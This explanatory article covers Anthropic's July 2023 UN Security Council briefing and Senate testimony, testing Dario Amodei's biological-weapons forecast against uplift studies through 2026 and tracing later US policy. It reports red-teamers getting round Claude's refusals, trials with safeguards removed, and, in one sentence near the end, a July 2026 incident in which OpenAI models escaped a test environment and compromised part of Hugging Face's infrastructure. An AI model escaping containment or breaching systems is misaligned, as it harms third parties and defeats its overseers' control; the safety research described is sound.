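# Anthropic's July 2023 testimony to the US Senate and briefing to the UN Security Council

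## What were the two appearances, and how did they come about?

On 18 July 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the San Francisco artificial intelligence company Anthropic, briefed the United Nations Security Council at its first formal meeting on AI. On 21 July Anthropic and six other companies made voluntary safety promises at the White House. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and another co-founder, testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate on 25 July, and those promises came up repeatedly at the hearing. He warned that within two to three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Both men asked governments to build up the means to test AI systems.

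### Anthropic in the summer of 2023

Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic, as Silicon Republic noted that month. Amodei was one of them, and The Independent reported that Clark was another. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a type of US for-profit company that binds itself to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, described that purpose as leading by example in techniques that make AI systems safer and more controllable.

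Amodei also explained why his company was building something he considered dangerous. He said the benefits would be profound if the risks could be contained, and that if the United States gave the technology up, it would pass to adversaries. He added that the best defences against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so a safety-minded company needed to work at the leading edge.

Anthropic also had a product to sell. This was Claude, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) announced the release of a new version, with a public website, on 11 July, a week before Clark's speech. Google held a sizeable stake in the company. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Josh Hawley cited press reports at the hearing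 that Google had invested $300 million for at least 10 percent of Anthropic. Amodei replied that this "sounds broadly correct" and added that Google controlled no board seats. Anthropic nonetheless had a reputation in Washington for restraint. On the morning of the hearing, Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) introduced Amodei as the head of a company known for releasing its products slowly and carefully.

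### The months before

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users in two months, a figure UN Secretary-General António Guterres later quoted to the Security Council. Politicians who had paid little attention to AI now wanted to hear from the people making it. On 4 May 2023, President Biden met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House.

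Twelve days later the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held its first hearing on AI, and the July hearing was a follow-up to it. The witnesses were OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and New York University professor Gary Marcus, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened with a recording of a synthetic copy of his voice reading words that ChatGPT had written.

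At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei and the heads of other leading AI companies signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the two professors who would testify beside him in July. The Senate panel therefore included nobody who thought such fears overblown, which is relevant context for the witnesses' agreement in the transcript.

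### The Security Council, 18 July

Clark's invitation came out of a British initiative. The presidency of the Security Council rotates monthly among its fifteen members, and the United Kingdom, which held it in July 2023, made AI one of its signature events. The meeting fitted a wider British campaign on AI. The government had published a white paper on regulating AI in March, and in June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced that the country would host the first major summit on AI safety later in the year.

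*Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a forecast posted on 2 July by the independent monitoring organisation Security Council Report, listed the expected briefers as Guterres; Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind; and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. By the middle of the month Clark had replaced Hassabis, while Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had replaced Lee. *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023), sent by the British ambassador to the UN, Barbara Woodward, named the new pair and included the concept note that set the terms of the discussion. The note covered hopeful uses of AI, such as monitoring ceasefires and forecasting where people will flee, along with the risks of cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons of mass destruction.

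The Council had discussed technology before, in meetings on cybersecurity and peacekeeping in 2021 and on technology and security in 2022, but it had never held a meeting on AI alone. Security Council Report expected, in its preview of 17 July, that members would disagree over whether the Council was the right forum, and they did, Russia most openly.

A briefing is one of the mildest steps the Security Council can take. Rule 39 of its procedure lets it invite people it considers competent to supply it with information. These guests speak before the member states and have no vote. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), the session opened at 10.05 a.m. with James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, in the chair. Guterres spoke first, then Clark, then Yi Zeng. The President closed the meeting at 12.15 p.m., directly after the last national statement,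 without replies from the briefers.

The Council can follow a briefing with a resolution, which needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member and can bind every UN member state. It can also issue a presidential statement, which all fifteen members must agree to. Security Council Report had written at the start of July that it anticipated no outcome, and the meeting ended without a decision. In her note, Woodward had suggested more modest aims. Members could give experts a platform, affirm the need for international cooperation and take account of AI when they next wrote mandates and resolutions. Clark spoke to an audience of governments, and his remarks entered the official record.

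Clark valued the UN briefing as a sign of how far AI policy had come, recalling that it had until recently been a backwater (Clark, 2023). He published the text of his speech as *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, and estimated that it differs from what he said aloud by about twenty words.

### The White House commitments, 21 July

Three days later Amodei stood with executives of the other companies at the White House, as a photograph in Yao's *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (2023) shows. The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Much of the vocabulary for the Senate hearing came from their eight promises, which the White House set out in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

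The first was red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it do harm, often with relevant experts. The companies were to use both their own staff and outsiders, and to give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the control of physical systems, self-copying and bias. Red teaming is exploratory, unlike an evaluation, which is a repeatable test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For weapons, the White House wanted companies to examine how a system might "lower barriers to entry". Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as the internet.

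The companies also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect their unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, so its developer can no longer monitor or withdraw it. In 2023 the usual term was "open source", which Amodei called "a little bit of a misnomer" for large models from rich companies. Meta was already releasing models this way, and Blumenthal and Hawley had written to the company about one of them, LLaMA.

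The remaining promises covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, watermarks or similar marks of origin on AI-made sound and images, public reports on what each new model can and cannot do, research on harms to society, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

How far the commitments bound the companies depended on their detailed terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* called the explicit focus on such models notable. But the White House applied the commitments about particular models only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it included GPT-4 and Claude 2 in that frontier. Read literally, those commitments covered no model then on the market. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed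 the test to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

The administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies meant them to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. At the hearing four days later, Blumenthal told the witnesses that the commitments were "unspecific and unenforceable", though he welcomed them as a start.

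Later research largely supports him. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, Anthropic second with 80, and Apple last with 13. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show red teaming in every risk area on the list.

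A zero in this scheme does not prove a broken promise, because the companies had undertaken to publish reports under only one of the eight headings, and a firm may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. The vague text also made scoring harder, and the two scorers, working separately, agreed on about three quarters of their initial scores. The most important finding for judging the commitments is that, as Wang and colleagues point out, nobody had set up a mechanism to check whether the companies did what they said. The promises outlasted the administration that obtained them, in that nobody formally undid them, even after Biden's executive order on AI was rescinded.

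### The Senate hearing, 25 July

The hearing, "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation", began at 3:07 p.m. in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building. Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, presided. Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was ranking member, the leading senator of the minority party on the subcommittee. The transcript lists five of the subcommittee's eleven members as present: Blumenthal, Hawley, the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Jon Ossoff, and the Republican Marsha Blackburn. It was a travel day, and Blumenthal arrived late from the airport.

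Amodei testified with Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. All three took an oath and gave short opening statements. The senators then questioned them in seven-minute rounds until the hearing closed at 5:22 p.m.

A Senate witness in effect testifies twice, in writing and in person. The written testimony goes to the members beforehand and is later printed in the record. Amodei's was six pages long and divided the dangers of AI into short-term, medium-term and long-term. The spoken statement is a summary, and Amodei used his to discuss only the medium-term risks, especially those involving biology. The senators then ask questions, which a witness can prepare for but not control. Hawley used his first turn to ask who owned Anthropic. At the end he asked each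 witness what Congress should do at once, and Amodei gave a more exact timetable than he had in either of his prepared texts. Clark had faced no such questioning in New York.

The subcommittee handles legal questions about technology and social media. It can gather evidence, put witnesses on record and help its members draft bills, but it cannot make law. A bill usually needs the full committee's approval first, and must then pass both the Senate and the House of Representatives before going to the president. Blumenthal wanted the hearing to help "write real laws, enforceable laws". A few weeks earlier, he and Hawley had introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, which shields social media platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post.

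Hawley doubted that the Senate would act. He said that in his time there he had seen plenty of talk about the big technology companies but "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote on meaningful legislation. Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks for further written questions, and the subcommittee met on AI again in September, with witnesses including Brad Smith of Microsoft and William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia, as Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Judiciary Hearing on Oversight of A.I* records.

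## What did Amodei warn of, and has his forecast held up?

In his written testimony, Amodei sorted AI risks into three groups by when he expected them to arrive. The short-term risks, already present or imminent, were invasions of privacy, copyright disputes, bias, factual errors and propaganda. The medium-term risks would come in two to three years, when AI systems might be good enough at science and engineering that people could use them to cause large-scale destruction. The same skills could shift the balance of power between nations. The long-term risks came from increasingly autonomous systems that people might struggle to control. At the extreme, he wrote, a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards could threaten humanity. He left employment out of these groups because he expected AI's effect on jobs to take a different form in each period.

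He wanted the senators to concentrate on the medium-term risks, which he considered both imminent and severe. The short-term risks were in the news every day, and Congress already had proposals about them. He considered the long-term risks "at least potentially real" but too abstract and distant for policymakers to approach directly, and thought that working on nearer dangers would prepare them. The medium-term risks he named included misuse of AI in cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry "and especially biology", the field in which Anthropic had done its own research.

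### The arithmetic of progress

Amodei based his forecast of two to three years partly on how fast he believed AI was improving. He wrote that multiplying the number of chips used to train a system, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms gives a rough measure of the system's power. Developers were using two to five times as many chips each year. Chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling roughly every year.

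He left the multiplication to his readers. A doubling every two years is growth of about 1.4 times a year, so the slow ends of his ranges multiply to about 6 (2 × 1.4 × 2) and the fast ends to 20 (5 × 2 × 2). Compounded over his forecast period, they give these totals:

| Growth in training inputs | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of each range | about 6 times | about 30 times | about 180 times |
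| Fast end of each range | 20 times | 400 times | 8,000 times |

Even the lowest of these totals is a very large change, which was Amodei's point. But after three years the fast estimate is more than forty times the slow one. Both measure what goes into training, and neither gives a date for any particular ability. At OpenAI, from 2018, Amodei had helped to document that models improve smoothly as these inputs grow, which was good reason to expect better models in 2025 than in 2023. To predict when a model could guide a beginner through making a weapon, he also needed to know how much input that ability takes, which nobody had measured. A beginner's success also depends on manual skill, materials and time, none of which grows with the supply of chips.

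### The study behind the warning

Amodei relied on six months of research at Anthropic to connect faster chips to the risk of biological attacks. The company published an outline of this research the day after the hearing. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how Anthropic staff spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts, who probed the model through a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that covered the public version. The experts first defined what information would be dangerous, and how accurate and how frequent it would have to be. They learned to get round the model's refusals, and Anthropic developed quantitative evaluations of the model's capabilities.

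The model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though this was infrequent in most, but not all, of the areas studied. Amodei told the Senate that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps in producing a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". The extrapolation was based on the observation that larger models did better. Anthropic also expected access to tools to help.

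The company withheld the details because it considered them too sensitive to publish. Amodei offered senators a private briefing and said that officials who had already been briefed found the results disquieting. This was a defensible way to handle dangerous information, but outsiders could not check the scores or judge how hard the questions were. They had to trust a company that was both selling the technology and asking for it to be regulated.

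A more basic weakness was that the 2023 study had no control group, so its findings on uplift were informed expert opinion rather than measurement. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor "relative to solely having internet access" and make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It called both effects "likely small today" but growing fast. Measuring the speed-up against a search engine was among the experiments it still wanted to run.

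### How the wording changed

Amodei gave more than one version of the forecast on the same day, and the differences affect how to judge it. In writing, he said there was a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He said far more people might then have the "technical capability" for a large-scale attack.

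The spoken statement in the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript has no such condition. It also refers to action rather than capability, with AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". Before Amodei spoke, Blumenthal had given an even shorter timetable, saying that some of the witnesses put the worst biological dangers two years away and that it might be less.

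In his closing answer to Hawley, Amodei gave the years as "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024". In his next sentence he again made the warning conditional, saying that without restraints on what people could do with AI systems, "we're going to have a really bad time". The written version of his forecast is the fairest to test because he had time to choose its words. It covered the period from July 2025 to July 2026.

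### The first controlled studies

Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, supplied the missing comparison with the internet in January 2024. RAND's head had voiced similar concerns to the Senate before Amodei did. Small teams played attackers and drew up plans, some using only the internet and others also using one of two language models. Graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were with and without a model.

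OpenAI ran a trial the same month with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Participants who had GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers than those with the internet alone, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant.

These results were consistent with Anthropic's view that the effects were small in 2023. They could not refute a forecast about later models, and RAND's participants had used public versions that often refused to help. Both studies also measured what people could write down, and later research has found very different results on paper and at the laboratory bench.

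### On paper, a clear effect

In early 2025, AI models began to outscore specialists on a test of virology troubleshooting designed by the non-profit SecureBio. The questions concern experiments that have gone wrong, and each specialist answered questions in their own field. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of the specialists, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year.

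Beginners can draw on much of this knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biology up to 13 hours to work on computer-based problems. Those with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert score. The models' safeguards did not prevent this. The novices still did worse than the same models working alone, so they did not get everything the models could provide.

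Anthropic ran a test closer to the scenario Amodei had described. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave people, in groups of eight to ten, up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. The groups were small, and Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and practical skill.

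When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of security and misuse protections it had never applied before. The company said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections include automated filters that monitor users' questions and the model's answers, and block a narrow class of dangerous material in real time.

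That was 22 months after the hearing, close to the start of Amodei's window. It is limited evidence for his forecast, because the company that made the prediction also made the assessment, and it described the decision as precautionary. It had been unable to rule out the danger, which is a much weaker finding than showing that the danger exists.

### In the laboratory, a much smaller one

Many biologists doubted that good advice would be enough, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no evidence that Claude improved their performance. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less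 of a barrier than many had suggested. The pilot was too small, and its procedures too easy, to settle whether Claude helps or how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is.

Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the pandemic-prevention non-profit Sentinel Bio. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The research non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory, in 39 sessions of four hours, on tasks that stood in for the steps of building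 a virus. They used a harmless virus. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The researchers detected no benefit on the measure they had chosen in advance.

The AI group did slightly better on the less demanding measures. In that group, 69 percent succeeded in growing and maintaining cells, against 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21. They also pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times.

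So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. Given these numbers, a large effect is unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible.

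Specialists had expected the AI group to do better. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues reported predictions they had collected beforehand from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median prediction was that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, with a median of 40 percent. If Amodei overestimated how quickly test scores would become practical skill, many experts made a similar mistake.

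There are two possible explanations for the gap. Beginners may have failed because they lacked hands-on skill, in which case better models might change little, or because the models gave them bad advice, which the next release could fix. The participants' own views are compatible with the first explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and those with AI found it less useful as the weeks went by.

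In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND found strong evidence for the latter (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They used the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to re-examine a step that participants could plan entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as completing this step, but the researchers found that only 29 of them had gone on to use a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 21 percent of the 56 but 41 percent of the 29. The researchers also report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025, and that they cope better with badly worded questions.

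Jia, Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), arguing that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. All of this makes the 2025 trial a poor guide to current models, but we can't infer from it how much better a beginner would do with one. Even after learning the result, the forecasters expected only 7 percent of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat.

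### The assessments of 2026

Anthropic now makes firmer judgements about its own models. It uses the label CB-1 for a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 for one that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model. It placed the model below CB-2, though with much less confidence than for its predecessors, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. According to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*, the company still found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make chemical or biological weapons.

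Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same CB-1 treatment in July. By September, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities. It again placed the model short of CB-2, with some uncertainty.

CB-1 is closest to what Amodei predicted in 2023, because it concerns people who could not manage alone. However, "meaningfully help" still falls some way short of filling in all the missing pieces. The published basis for these ratings is also hard for others to assess. MCNAIR's independent review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 highlighted how much Anthropic depends on labour-intensive tests with human participants.

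There is less public evidence about open-weight models, although the question is more pressing for them because anyone who downloads one can remove its protections. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trial for Meta, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, all of which had released open-weight models.

### Scoring the forecast

Amodei's warning included separate claims that need different evidence. He said models would become expert in the relevant biology, and they did, on about the schedule he gave. He also said beginners would do better with their help. Beginners clearly do better on desk-based tasks, but in the laboratory the benefit was modest at most in mid-2025, though it may well have grown since.

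The last and most serious claim is that many more people would be able to carry out large-scale attacks. None of these studies shows that. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials and set the tasks separately, so nobody had to obtain supplies, set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the wider gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and the actual danger.

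Misuse is no longer hypothetical, but the known cases do not fit the forecast well. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked users whose work with Claude could have helped develop biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). The physician Céline Gounder said that there were five cases and that the people involved were scientists (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*), whereas Amodei had been concerned about people without scientific training.

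Whether an attack has happened is a poor test of Amodei's forecast. He predicted what could follow if developers and governments did not put safeguards in place, and developers, including Anthropic, then put some in place. We would expect no attack if he was right and the filters worked, if he was wrong, or if hardly anyone has tried. Such events are also rare. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed put the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, at 0.3 percent, and lowered their estimate to 0.2 percent after seeing the trial results.

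The better test is what people can do with models whose safeguards are off, because that is the condition Amodei attached to his forecast. Anthropic's planning trials and the Active Site experiment both came close to that condition. They support a cautious reading of the forecast, in which AI would begin to give real help to non-experts by 2025 or 2026. When the three years ended in July 2026, public evidence had not confirmed the stronger reading, that models would by then supply everything a would-be attacker lacked.

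## What did Amodei ask Congress to do, and what came of it?

Amodei's forecast depended on whether anyone put safeguards in place. He ended his written testimony by asking Congress to secure the AI supply chain, require safety tests for powerful new models, and fund the science that would make those tests reliable. By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring the tests. Presidents and federal agencies had acted on parts of the other two requests but had later undone some of that work.

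### The three recommendations

Amodei wanted the United States to protect the AI supply chain, both to keep the country's lead and to keep the technology from "bad actors". He described the chain as running from the machines that make chips, through the chips, to the trained models that companies like his keep on their servers. Models are included because anyone who steals one gets the benefit of all the earlier stages. He therefore wanted Anthropic and other frontier developers to be required to meet strict cybersecurity standards. He counted both theft and "uncontrolled release" as kinds of export.

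His second request was for a testing and auditing regime that would require safety tests of new, more powerful models during development and before release. He compared these models to cars and airplanes, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed. Developers would test at regular checkpoints during training so they could deal with a dangerous ability before training went too far. National security risks would come first, but the tests could also cover bias, privacy, child safety, copyright and a system's capacity to escape human control. The White House commitments already included some testing, but Amodei wanted a law that extended it to all models and allowed release only of those that passed.

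Amodei wrote that because AI systems are hard to control even when developers put safety first, strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown" in AI development, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped companies would instead compete to be the first to meet them. The warning about a slowdown appears only in his written testimony, not in his spoken summary.

Amodei's third request addressed a weakness in the second. Nobody could reliably find all of a model's bad behaviours without first releasing it to many users, which is what creates the danger. He wanted Congress to fund research on measurement and suggested that NIST, the federal measurement agency, oversee the process. He also backed the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public pool of computing power and data, because it could support research that did not depend on a company.

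Amodei called the three requests "synergistic". Controls on the supply chain would give the United States enough of a lead to impose strict rules on its own companies without falling behind. Those rules would also need better measurement, without which, he told Blumenthal, the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". The argument depends heavily on the supply chain controls, because if rivals can get the chips or steal the models anyway, the lead shrinks and the case for accepting a slowdown at home weakens.

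### What he added under questioning

The prepared texts did not specify what kind of body should enforce the tests or what should happen when a test turned out to be wrong. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Amodei was "very agnostic" about whether Congress created a new agency or gave existing ones more power, as long as it acted fast. He expected that testers would at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, pass a model that later proved unsafe, so he agreed there had to be a way to recall or modify such a model. He also supported mandatory reporting of serious incidents, which he did not think would hold back innovation.

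Blumenthal had heard of a company that used graduate students as testers, while Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts, and he asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that the standard should be very high, but he was more concerned that the rules have "some living element", so that regulators could drop a test once they learned it did not work.

Amodei saw room for small and medium-sized open-weight models, and thought the risks of those released so far were "relatively limited". But he said that if developers kept giving up control of larger and larger models by releasing their weights, they were going down "a very dangerous path".

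The two professors wanted the government to do more. Yoshua Bengio called for licences for people and organisations, with standard duties to assess and reduce harm, and for a single agency that could represent the United States abroad. Stuart Russell also thought an agency was unavoidable. He wanted the law to force systems off the market if they broke certain rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons, and to keep them off until the company could show that it would never happen again. Such a rule might put a company out of business, which Russell saw as its merit because it would give developers a strong reason to understand their own systems.

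### How the senators and the press responded

Blumenthal had settled on a regulatory agency before the witnesses spoke. He cared more about its funding and powers than its name, and wanted "a cop on the AI beat" that would also fund research into countermeasures. His opening list of possible rules already included licences for high-risk development and a testing and auditing regime, so the witnesses did not put either on his agenda.

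Hawley was more interested in who owned the technology. He asked about Google's stake in Anthropic and whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. Amodei said this was not happening at present and that he could not speak for the future. He said the relationship was mainly about hardware, since Google's investment came with a commitment to spend money on Google's cloud computing. Hawley replied that control of AI by a handful of companies and governments was "a huge, huge problem". He was more receptive on the supply chain, but he asked about banning Chinese components, whereas Amodei was worried about American products ending up in the wrong hands.

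Much of the remaining time went to election deepfakes, phone scams, musicians' incomes and the pay of Kenyan workers who had screened disturbing material for ChatGPT. The next day, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) said Hawley's questions were about Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and offshored jobs.

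The press led with biological weapons. BNN Bloomberg (2023) and Fox News also reported the policy requests, though Fox described the first as limits on equipment exports, which left out the part that would have bound Anthropic itself. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) praised witnesses and senators for a substantive discussion of existential risk. The Center is an advocacy group that favours such regulation, so its approval is weak evidence of wider opinion in Washington.

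### Chips and model weights

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, nine months before the hearing, so Amodei was asking for more of an existing policy. The Biden administration tightened the rules in October 2023. In January 2025 it issued the first export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, which came close to Amodei's idea of the model as the last link in the AI supply chain. The Trump administration scrapped that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. In December 2025 Trump said he would let the chip maker Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than the previous rules allowed.

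Policy tightened again in November 2026, when a rule took effect requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Amodei has lobbied for such controls throughout. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he credited them with much of the American lead and endorsed two further bills. But many people in Washington wanted chip controls for their own reasons, and the timing alone does not show that he influenced the policy.

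### The science of testing

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed NIST to write guidelines for red teaming and called for a pilot of the National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation launched the pilot in January 2024. In November 2023, the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Anthropic signed an agreement in August 2024 to give the institute access to its models before release.

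This is the closest match between what Amodei requested and what the government did, but the sequence of events doesn't show that his request led to the action. NIST was an obvious place for the work because it had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, and Anthropic was one of many organisations asking for it to have more money. Congress set aside a modest sum for the institute for 2024, up to $10 million, while Russell had told the senators that roughly $10 billion a month was going into start-ups pursuing human-level AI.

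Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. The institute survived, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal to make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before a model's release. Under that plan CAISI could not have blocked a model, and a developer could have gone ahead with the release if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore have depended on whether CAISI could keep up with every frontier release, which is the problem Amodei had described in 2023.

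### The missing law

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for legislation that included an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models. The framework was closer to Bengio's proposal and Blumenthal's opening remarks than to Amodei's proposal. The executive order that followed in October required developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results to the government, but did not require them to pass any tests. The reporting requirement ended with the order.

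The two senators tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and barred developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part. This was much closer to Amodei's request, though again the similarity does not prove that he influenced the bill. Congress did not pass it. A year later, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington".

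In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that Amodei wanted the order to make testing mandatory. He also wanted the government to have the power to block a release, with safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

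Two days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The government did stop a release, but without the published standards and legal limits that Amodei had asked for.

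All the witnesses supported a duty to report incidents, but that duty has come mainly from outside Congress. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to European regulators and the public. LawAI contrasts this with recent assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events.

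### Did Anthropic keep to its position?

Anthropic did not take the same position throughout. The first real test of that position was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and answer to the state for them. In a public letter that July, Anthropic offered support only if legislators changed the bill. It wanted California to drop a proposed regulatory division and most of the state's power to act before harm occurred, and to rely instead on holding developers responsible for catastrophes. A year earlier, Amodei had told the Senate that the best case was "basically prior restraint", with tests that caught dangers before a model's release.

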